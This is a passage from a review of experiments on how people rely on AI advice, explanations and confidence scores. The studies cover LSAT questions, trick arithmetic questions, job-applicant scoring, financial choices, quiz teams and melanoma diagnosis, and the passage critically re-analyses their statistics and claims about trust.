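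The groups differed in more than the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and reasons for the group with written reasons, while another model, DCNet, supplied the answers and probabilities. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each group. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that written reasons hide errors, and because groups of 20 would reveal only a large effect, it gives equally weak evidence that they don't.

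Participants could have made better use of the AI's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer when its top option is more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the participants themselves. It would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than participants did, but it would have accepted 95 per cent of the AI's right answers. These participants lost accuracy mostly by overruling the AI when its answer was right and had a clear lead.

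### Law-school questions

The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT-5, which again got six right. One group saw reasons written by the AI, and another saw reasons from human experts. Bansal and colleagues had adapted the expert reasons from a commercial preparation guide and partly written them themselves.

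| What people saw | Agreement rate (per cent) | Recovery rate (per cent) | Final accuracy (per cent) | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 | (not reported) |
| Answer and AI's reasons | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 | 4.40 |
| Answer and experts' reasons | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 | 3.85 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 3.26 |

People who read the AI's reasons were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. They scored 24 percentage points higher than people who saw only the AI's answer. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of its right answers and about eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. Nobody answered the questions without AI, so we can't be certain that this was synergy.

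But the joint-accuracy formula implies that people with these agreement and recovery rates would do worse than the AI alone if the AI were right more than about 81 per cent of the time.

The evidence that reasons helped people catch errors is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic for both, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is unclear whether the difference in correction rates was significant. The rates correspond to 38 corrections out of 80 with the AI's reasons and 22 out of 80 with only its answer. Even if we treat the 80 decisions in each group as independent, which they weren't, the true difference could be from about 5 to 35 percentage points.

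The three groups with ratings ranked in the same order on felt understanding as on accuracy, so a developer who chose a format by its ratings would have picked the right one. But two rankings of three groups would match by chance one time in six. The group averages also don't show whether the people who felt they understood were the ones who decided well.

The probabilities probably failed on these questions because participants could not use them to find the errors. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not it was right. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT-5 to state its probabilities, whereas DCNet's came from its own calculations.

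Cohen and colleagues have changed their conclusions between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, they described a "persuasion paradox", in which written explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. They suggested that written explanations helped little with the puzzles because people had to translate the words back into shapes. In the current version, they conclude that no form of support is best for every task, and stress that the differences between formats on the puzzles were not significant. This is closer to the evidence, because the law-school result, which was already in the earlier version, is hard to reconcile with a general paradox.

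The newer conclusion also goes slightly beyond the data. The puzzles used pictures and the law questions used words, but the two tasks also differed in which AI gave the advice and what its reasons covered. For the law questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and showed people the text unedited. Even when the AI chose wrongly, people presumably still saw a comment on the right option, which may have helped them more than the task being in words.

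### Reasons for predictions that nobody can check

A reader can check each sentence about a law question against the argument on the screen, but she can't check an AI's prediction about a stranger this way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts, such as the pupil's study time and absences, and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions.

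None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. However, people followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction only. The extremely persuasive text, with its exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect on reliance. Readers may have found it off-putting, and they also took much longer to decide.

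People who follow an AI more often should do better if it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Suppose an explanation makes people accept both right and wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often. They gain 3.5 points on the right ones and lose 1.5 on the wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by two points. For accuracy to stay the same, acceptance of wrong predictions has to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although they had not planned this analysis. Accuracy may also have risen by a point or two, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

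People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling when to follow it. Thirty per cent of them were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who also saw a neutral explanation and about 23 per cent of those who saw a persuasive one. These differences could be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the explanations helped anyone judge a particular prediction. The explanations added little because GPT-4o had only the facts already in the table.

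### A faithful account of bad data

An explanation can also mislead when it describes the AI's calculation correctly. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the main influences on each forecast into a short text. No people took part in the tests. The same two language models played the readers and made all 2,730 judgements.

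In one test, the researchers corrupted the data so that the household's past consumption looked far too low in the cold season and far too high in the warm season. The simulated readers had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30 per cent of the bad forecasts without an explanatory text, but only 15 per cent with one. The texts faithfully reported which figures had influenced the forecast but presented absurd figures as normal. An app that explains its reading of a badly lit photograph might reassure a person in the same way.

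The texts made no significant difference to accuracy in the other four tests, one of which included texts written about a different week. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the wrong one. The rise with the wrong text narrowly missed significance, so Lukassen and colleagues go too far in concluding that confidence depends on whether there is a text, not on what it contains. In another test, confidence was only slightly higher with the text than with the same figures alone, and the difference could easily have been chance.

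It is unknown whether people would react like these two language models. The test with corrupted forecasts is the part most worth repeating with people, because an experiment with only normal cases would not reveal the problem.

### When the AI gives the tempting wrong answer

When anyone can check an answer in a few seconds, a person who reads a wrong answer with a short justification has a good chance of catching the mistake. One example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

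In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven questions of this type. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a brief reason. People working alone were right 45.8 per cent of the time. People with the chatbot were right 71.0 per cent of the time when it gave the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it gave the wrong one.

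People asked the chatbot about just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people, because people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, and presumably many of them gave the same tempting answer. A better measure is the fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent. If the chatbot had no effect on questions where people didn't consult it, the fall was about 27 percentage points on the questions where they did. That is still a large effect for errors that people could have found with simple arithmetic. But someone who followed a wrong answer may have thought about it and found the reason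 convincing.

Confidence averaged 77.0 per cent with the chatbot and 65.3 per cent without it. Some of this increase was justified. With a chatbot that was right about half the time, people got about 51 per cent of the questions right, about five points more than people working alone. But people were already overconfident without the chatbot, and confidence rose by about twice as much as accuracy. Confidence also didn't fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

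In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. They still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for. Over-reliance of this kind therefore depends partly on effort and attention. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, and people using a chatbot at home usually have neither.

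The chatbot always gave a reason, so the experiments also can't show what effect the reasons had. People might have followed its answers just as often without them.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments make people choose an answer, but in life people can often admit they don't know and look for help elsewhere. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether AI changes how willing people are to admit this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

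In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The result was similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines.

The second experiment also measured confidence. Without AI, people gave themselves an average 30 per cent chance of being right and were right on 28 per cent of the questions. With AI, their average confidence was 76 per cent, but they were right on only 10 per cent. Some people must have replaced their own correct answers with the AI's wrong ones.

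Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining cost nothing. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5 per cent, so answering seemed worthwhile, and they declined only 2 per cent of the questions. But they were right 17 per cent of the time and lost about 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1 cent per question and should also have declined more often, since they answered four-fifths of the questions with an average confidence of 38 per cent. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the payments before every question, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions instead of 2 per cent.

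Since the AI was wrong by design, these experiments can't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, or that people should say "I don't know" more often when they have it. If an AI answered 90 per cent of such questions correctly, it would be sensible to stop declining to answer and copy the AI's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would decline as rarely with an AI that is usually right. The newer models they tried often answered these questions correctly, except for the hardest one.

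They also argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that. If the AI systems they used every day were usually right, it was reasonable to expect the same from this one and rely on it. The experiments do show that people didn't notice they were asking a kind of question the AI gets wrong. They also couldn't check its answers without finding the film, and the AI had instructions to keep its replies brief. The results therefore show the effect of getting an answer, with or without an explanation.

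### Whether it helps to be able to check each step

Written reasons worked best on the law-school questions, where everything a reader needed to test them was on the screen. But being able to check each step may not be enough for explanations to help, because people could check the answers to bat-and-ball type questions even more easily and still followed most of the wrong ones.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, provide further evidence against it. They asked students two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, that a patient person could in principle work out. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last conversation was about a question on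 which the student had little confidence, and the chatbot always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded students 76 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent.

This was a hard test. Before the conversations, students had done no better than chance on the questions, so the false answer probably often seemed as natural as the true one. The chatbot was also trying to persuade them, which ordinary assistants aren't instructed to do. The students could have checked its arguments, but the average conversation lasted little more than a minute.

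Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments did better than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Confident people may more often have known something that counted against a bad argument. That would fit Chen and colleagues' proof that explanations help people find errors only when combined with what they already know or believe.

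A conversation was much more persuasive than a bare statement of the chatbot's answer. Without feedback, students accepted 48 per cent of the answers from a chatbot that was always wrong and 38 per cent from one that was always right. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted 21 per cent and 67 per cent respectively, so they could learn from a chatbot's track record even when they couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

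Even when people can check an explanation, they therefore catch an error only if they suspect that something might be wrong, take the time to look and know enough to recognise it. The law-school reasons may have made this easier by discussing every option, so that readers could compare a case for B with a case for C without having to think of the alternatives themselves. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments varied how checkable the reasons were while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would use the same AI and questions throughout, and show people the answer alone, the answer with reasons for the chosen option, or the answer with reasons for every option.

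For many decisions, a lay person can check only some of the steps in the AI's explanation. The woman with the mole can see in her photograph that the border is even, but she can't confirm that an even border makes melanoma unlikely, or that it matters more than the mole's dark colour. The app's advice depends on all three claims. If confirming the first makes her more confident about the other two, an explanation she can partly check could mislead her more than one she can't check at all.

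## Experiments that trace trust's part in decisions

Two sentences about an even border might persuade the woman not to see a dermatologist by making her trust the app more. They might also persuade her without changing her trust, either because she finds the point about the border convincing in itself or because she is in a hurry and glad of a reason to stop thinking about it. A developer who wants to prevent missed melanomas needs to know which happened, because adjusting people's trust would help only in the first case.

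### Why a mediation analysis can't settle the question

Researchers usually study this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of an explanation into a part that passes through trust and a part that doesn't. Let a be the amount by which the explanation raises trust, b the amount by which reliance rises with each extra point of trust, and c′ the effect that remains. Then:

total effect = a·b + c′

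If researchers decide at random who sees an explanation, the explanation's effect on trust (a) and its total effect on decisions are causal. But the link between trust and decisions (b) is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign trust at random.

Suppose people make 12 decisions and then rate their trust. Those without explanations follow the AI four times on average, and those with explanations follow it six times. Suppose also that trust has no influence on their decisions, and that people rate it by thinking back and reporting half a point for each time they followed the AI. Average trust is then two points in one group and three in the other, so a = 1. Each extra point of trust goes with two more followed answers, so b = 2. The product, 2, equals the whole effect of explanations, so c′ is zero. A researcher using this analysis would attribute the whole effect to trust,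 although the decisions came first and produced the ratings.

Asking people about trust before they decide avoids this problem. But b could still be positive even if trust had no effect, because people who find a task hard may both trust the AI more and follow it more.

To show that trust affects decisions, researchers have to change it directly. They could tell a random half of participants that an independent laboratory had approved the system, show explanations to a random half of each group, and give everyone the same advice. If approval raised both trust and reliance, and explanations added little for people whose trust was already high, that would be good evidence that explanations affect reliance by raising trust. It wouldn't be proof, because explanations might raise trust only in people whose decisions don't depend on it, while other people's decisions depend on trust that explanations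 don't affect. The experiment could then produce the same average results even though explanations changed nobody's decisions by raising their trust.

It is easier to find evidence against trust. If explanations assigned at random change decisions but not trust, then trust probably isn't the reason.

### Competing paths in a car-pricing task

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each of several facts about the car had influenced the AI's answer. The model was right 98 per cent of the time in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to lower its accuracy in the experiment to 50 per cent. Participants never learned the correct prices.

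After the last car, participants rated how well they could see how the AI reached its recommendations (a form of felt understanding), how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues expected responsibility to matter because people think harder when they may have to justify a decision. Someone who holds the AI responsible for the result has less reason to check it.

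Over the 12 decisions, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help 0.6 times. The table gives the estimated strength of each path. The coefficients appear to be standardised, so 0.5 would mean that a rise of one standard deviation in the first quantity goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the second.

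| Path | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations → felt understanding | +0.192 | yes |
| Felt understanding → trust in the AI's competence | +0.796 | yes |
| Felt understanding → responsibility placed on the AI | +0.664 | yes |
| Trust in competence → harmful changes | +0.265 | yes |
| Responsibility → harmful changes | +0.327 | yes |
| Felt understanding → harmful changes, directly | −0.255 | yes |
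| Trust in competence → helpful changes | +0.078 | no |
| Responsibility → helpful changes | +0.125 | no |
| Felt understanding → helpful changes, directly | +0.029 | no |

Felt understanding is associated with 0.211 more harmful changes through trust and 0.217 more through responsibility, but 0.255 fewer directly, for a net 0.173 more. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people spot bad advice but also make them more willing to accept it, and that the second effect is larger.

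This may be right, but the evidence for each path is weaker than the table suggests. People gave all three ratings after their decisions, as in the invented example above. One item asked whether the outcome was the "responsibility (contribution)" of the AI. Someone who had taken four of the AI's answers would rightly agree with this more than someone who had taken none. Matschak and colleagues compared their model with some alternatives, including one in which trust and responsibility influence each other, but none in which the decisions came first.

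The helpful direct path also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without it, people who felt they understood the AI made harmful changes slightly more often (a correlation of 0.14). The association becomes negative only among people with equal trust and responsibility ratings. Felt understanding and trust had a correlation of 0.77, so few people differed much on one but not the other, which makes estimates of this kind unstable.

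The researchers did randomise who received explanations, but that comparison shows a clear effect only on felt understanding, which rose by about 0.8 of a point. The published correlations imply that people with explanations also made about 0.3 more harmful changes than people without them, and rated the AI's competence about 0.3 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Neither of these differences is statistically significant with 200 people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations make people feel they understand, but it does not establish whether explanations raise trust or lead to more mistakes.

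Matschak and colleagues also describe a paradox in which explanations increase reliance on wrong advice but not on right advice. Their results don't support this overall, since felt understanding had almost the same total association with helpful changes (0.174) as with harmful ones (0.173). The researchers suggest reminding users that "Final decision authority remains with you". Showing that message to a random half of participants would directly test the responsibility path.

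### Surprise, trust and job applicants

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked about trust after every decision instead of once at the end. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk and rated each one's suitability from 0 to 100, helped by a score supposedly from an algorithm. The researchers had made up the scores so that three matched the judgements of graduate students in a pilot study and three were 40 per cent too low. The data were collected in 2022, but the results don't depend on that year's technology because no real AI was involved.

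Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade lowering the score heavily, although the CV showed that the grade was above average, so anyone who compared the two could have found the error.

People noticed that something was wrong with the low scores. Their own ratings differed from the algorithm's by 26.9 points on average when it was inaccurate and by 14.7 when it was accurate. With the inaccurate algorithm, they were also more likely to say that its score was unexpected, which Hunsicker and colleagues call expectation violation. They also trusted it less (2.53 compared with 2.97 on a five-point scale).

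In the mediation analysis, expectation violation accounted for all of the difference in trust, but for only 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which people moved further from inaccurate scores. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the other 7.0 points are unexplained because the algorithm's number acted as an anchor, pulling people's ratings towards it whatever they thought of it. Anchoring probably happened, but it would keep people close to an inaccurate score, and the unexplained points are movement away from it. Another possibility is that a single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of surprise, so some of surprise's effect is counted in the unexplained points.

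The order of events is again uncertain because participants entered their own rating before they answered the question about expectations. Someone who has just given 60 to an applicant with a much lower score will call that score unexpected, whether surprise caused the disagreement or merely describes it. Hunsicker and colleagues' preregistered plan put perceived competence in the middle of the chain. They moved expectation violation there while writing the paper because it made more theoretical sense. This is a reasonable argument, but it means the order is based on theory rather than the data.

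The result for explanations doesn't depend on any of this. The charts raised felt understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale. They did not make people more surprised by the bad scores, and people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores. Yet ratings of trust and competence were practically the same with and without charts. Explanations moved people's decisions in the wrong direction, and reported trust played no part in this. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, and a single question might miss a small rise in trust.

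It also casts doubt on the largest coefficient in the car-pricing study. People who feel that they understand an AI tend to trust it, but when researchers increased that feeling in this experiment, trust did not change.

### Preferring people but following AI

If trust determined how much people relied on advice, those who distrust AI should change their minds less when it advises them. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments with more than 1,250 people, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026. Musso's earlier abstract, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, says the work started from algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advisers to AI.

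According to *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, participants first said whether they preferred financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then looked at investments that could win or lose them real money and provisionally decided how much to put in. Each participant then got a recommendation from a human or an AI adviser, assigned at random, and could change the amount. Musso and Kappes (2023) describe two such experiments, one in which 138 people made 32 decisions each and another in which 578 people made 26 each.

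In all three published experiments, AI advice moved people about as much as human advice did, even though they preferred human advisers. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser but were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with whether a particular recommendation looks sensible.

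This is stronger evidence than a mediation analysis of ratings collected afterwards, because participants stated their preference before they saw any advice and the researchers randomly assigned the adviser. However, the researchers didn't randomise trust or assess whether the advice was good. Someone who gives equal weight to human and AI advice may be right to do so or may be following both too readily. Random assignment also removed the main way distrust would normally matter, since outside the laboratory a person who distrusts AI may never ask it for advice.

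Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, came closer to changing trust directly. People chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants were told that a bank provided it and had an interest in the choice. Although a conflict of interest is a good reason for distrust, disclosing it either didn't make people distrustful or didn't change their choices even though it did. Either explanation would count against disclosure as a safeguard.

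Higher trust can also leave decisions unchanged. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared people who discussed a charitable donation with an AI, with another person, or not at all. They rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the person, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Human advice had no effect either, so people may have already made up their minds about giving, in which case trusting the adviser more could not have changed their donations.

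Other research suggests that who gives the advice does matter. In a field experiment on investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) found that people took up more of an AI's advice when a human adviser was involved, largely because the advice then had more emotional appeal, not because they thought it was better. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* reports similar results from imaginary scenarios about choosing a fund. Participants listened more to a romantic partner, with or without AI assistance, than to an AI alone, and their feeling that the adviser cared about them explained this better than their belief in the adviser's ability. This explanation again rests on a statistical analysis of ratings, and the choice was hypothetical. But if it holds, questionnaires about competence, like the one in the car-pricing study, may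 measure the wrong kind of trust.

### Letting an AI answer alone

In all of these experiments, people saw the advice before deciding what to do with it. When people delegate, however, they have to decide whether to let the AI act without knowing what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both kinds of decision in the same people. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams with 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent, and played 24 matches.

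On some questions, any player or AI could buzz in and answer at once, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team that no longer wanted an AI to buzz in could mute it for the rest of the game. On other questions, the team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from its two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Muted AIs still made suggestions on these questions, so a team could stop an AI from answering alone and still use its suggestions.

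An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted more on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Sometimes one mistake was enough for a team to mute an AI. When a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, an AI buzzed in and answered Willy Wonka with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team muted it immediately.

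Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and those eight achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had already lost the team points. Players could see which answers were right, feedback that users of a medical app lack, yet they still needed several mistakes before they acted on it.

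When teams could see the suggestions, they were more likely to miss a right suggestion (3.9 per cent) than to give up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7 per cent). The AIs' confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right in a disagreement. Agreement was more influential, and sometimes harmful. If one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team passed over the other AI's right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But quotations and superficial similarity to the question also swayed people, and neither predicted whether an AI was correct.

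Gor and colleagues inferred trust from behaviour rather than from a questionnaire, so the study can't show that an attitude caused the muting. It does show that people judge an AI by its record when they have to decide before seeing its answer, and by the answer's content and whether anyone agrees with it when they can see the answer.

### Whether trust is a cause or a report

Trust seems to predict reliance best when people have to commit themselves before they see any advice, for instance by choosing an adviser, or when researchers ask about trust straight after a decision. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, people who reported more trust stayed closer to the algorithm's scores, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.25 between trust and following advice in the student-support experiment. When people rate their trust seconds after accepting or rejecting a score, their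 answers partly reflect what they have just done.

Reported trust and decisions diverge once people see the advice and can react to its content. A low number can lower an estimate, a bar chart can make a bad score look carefully worked out, and a sensible-sounding recommendation can sway someone who dislikes AI, all without changing people's reported trust.

Trust therefore probably affects whether people consult an AI or let it act alone, although even here the evidence is mostly correlational. There is little good evidence that trust causes people to accept a particular answer, and trust ratings given after a decision are better read as reports than as evidence of a cause until an experiment that changes trust directly shows otherwise. If trust works this way, a public warning that made people more distrustful of AI in general might stop some of them from using a mole app, including some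 whose melanoma it would have caught, and leave the others just as likely to believe the app when it was wrong.

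## Experiments with professionals

Chen and colleagues' proof implies that explanations help only people who already know something about the subject. If so, professionals should gain more from them than lay people do. A family doctor who reads about a mole's even border, for example, can compare the description with the hundreds of moles she has seen. Results so far are mixed. Written reasons did not measurably improve family doctors' diagnoses, but they seemed to improve radiologists' diagnoses. People who screen innovations decided no better with written reasons than with a recommendation alone.

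### Lay people judging moles

The study of family doctors also tested lay people, on almost the same problem that the woman with the mole faced. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave 623 people without medical training a short lesson on recognising melanoma and then showed them 12 photographs of moles. (*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title.) Half showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. Participants judged each mole with and without an AI that always got ten of the 12 right. Some saw its answer with a confidence score, and others saw a heatmap, three similar images or written reasons.

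The researchers' own image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote the reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain it. Its explanations could therefore be plausible, but they were not a record of how the classifier had worked.

People were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with AI. They would have scored 83.3 per cent by copying the AI every time. Most of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so an overall gain of about 6 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. Such an app would save the woman some needless appointments but barely reduce her chance of missing a cancer.

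The table shows how many percentage points each kind of support added to people's accuracy or took away from it.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we would expect if they differed mainly in how strongly they persuaded people.

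### A higher average can hide worse choices

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose written reasons. To see what they added to the bare answer, we can subtract the first row from the last. Written reasons raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 83.3 per cent of the time, the net effect is

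0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9 points.

The average rose because people saw five right answers for every wrong one. If an AI is right in a share p of cases and people behave in the same way, written reasons break even when

4.8p = 6.5(1 − p), so p = 6.5/11.3 = 0.575.

Adding the reasons would therefore lower the average if the AI were right less than about 58 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, people with written reasons do better than people with no AI only if the AI is right more than about 61 per cent of the time.

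Because the task has only two possible answers, the figures also show that the agreement rate rose by 4.8 points and the recovery rate fell by 6.5. This means that people became slightly worse at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all 12 photographs, they followed the AI about 5.1 points more often. A message that made people follow every answer 5.1 points more often would have raised their accuracy by 3.4 points, slightly more than the reasons did.

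These calculations treat the published averages as exact, but they are estimates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. The extra harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was statistically significant (p = .035), but Xu and colleagues' estimate of its size ranges from 0.3 to 9.3 points. At 9.3 points, the break-even accuracy would be about 66 per cent. The difference in discrimination is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that written reasons failed to improve discrimination is much stronger than the evidence that they reduced it.

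Other results also suggest that people were responding to something other than the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right, the advantage of written reasons over heatmaps and similar images was clearest among explanations the dermatologists rated poorly. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

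GPT-4V rarely invented symptoms. In one case, the classifier had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. An unusual mole may well be somewhat asymmetrical, and participants had learned to look for asymmetry as a warning sign. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry to expect in a harmless mole, but someone who had just read the list of warning signs would see that the photograph matched GPT-4V's description.

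Xu and colleagues collected their data in 2024 using one system, GPT-4V, and their instructions may have given it a confident tone, as they acknowledge. The sizes of these effects could differ with a newer model, which might describe moles more accurately and might sometimes refuse to defend a wrong diagnosis, but might also defend one more skilfully.

### Family doctors on a harder task

The 153 primary care physicians saw photographs of skin diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and typed up to three diagnoses in order of likelihood. The AI was right in about four out of five cases.

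Without AI, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in 11.5 per cent of cases and anywhere among their three diagnoses in 16 per cent. With AI, these figures rose to about 33 and 60 per cent. Many doctors evidently put the AI's diagnosis second or third. If they had always put it first, their first diagnosis would have been right in about 80 per cent of cases, so they relied on the AI far too little on this task.

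The doctors' accuracy rose most with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least with written reasons (17.7 points). The groups were so small that this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27), but the figures show little sign that adding written reasons helped doctors choose a diagnosis.

Wrong AI advice made almost no difference to the doctors' accuracy in any of the four groups. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from the AI's mistakes. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and uses the AI's reasons to check it, while a lay person uses them to form an opinion.

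This account is sensible, but the experiment supports it less than it seems to. Lay people started at about 70 per cent accuracy, so their scores had room to fall a long way. Doctors started at 11.5 per cent, so they could not have lost 21 points even if they had believed every wrong answer. Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, because she scores zero either way. To judge the account, we would need to know how often doctors wrote down the AI's wrong answers.

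The researchers made a fairer comparison by giving the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. Participants with less expertise in skin disease were also more likely to be deferential. But each person saw only two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. If those cases were as hard as the rest, a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have had about a three-in-four chance of getting them all wrong and being called deferential. Students may therefore look more deferential just because they know less dermatology.

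The same problem affects another of the study's conclusions, that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Among lay people, the deferential group had been right 65.8 per cent of the time without AI, compared with 72.5 per cent for the others. Weaker participants would be more likely to misjudge both of the photographs that the AI got wrong even if they gave it no more weight than anyone else did, so this comparison would favour the conclusion whether or not it is true.

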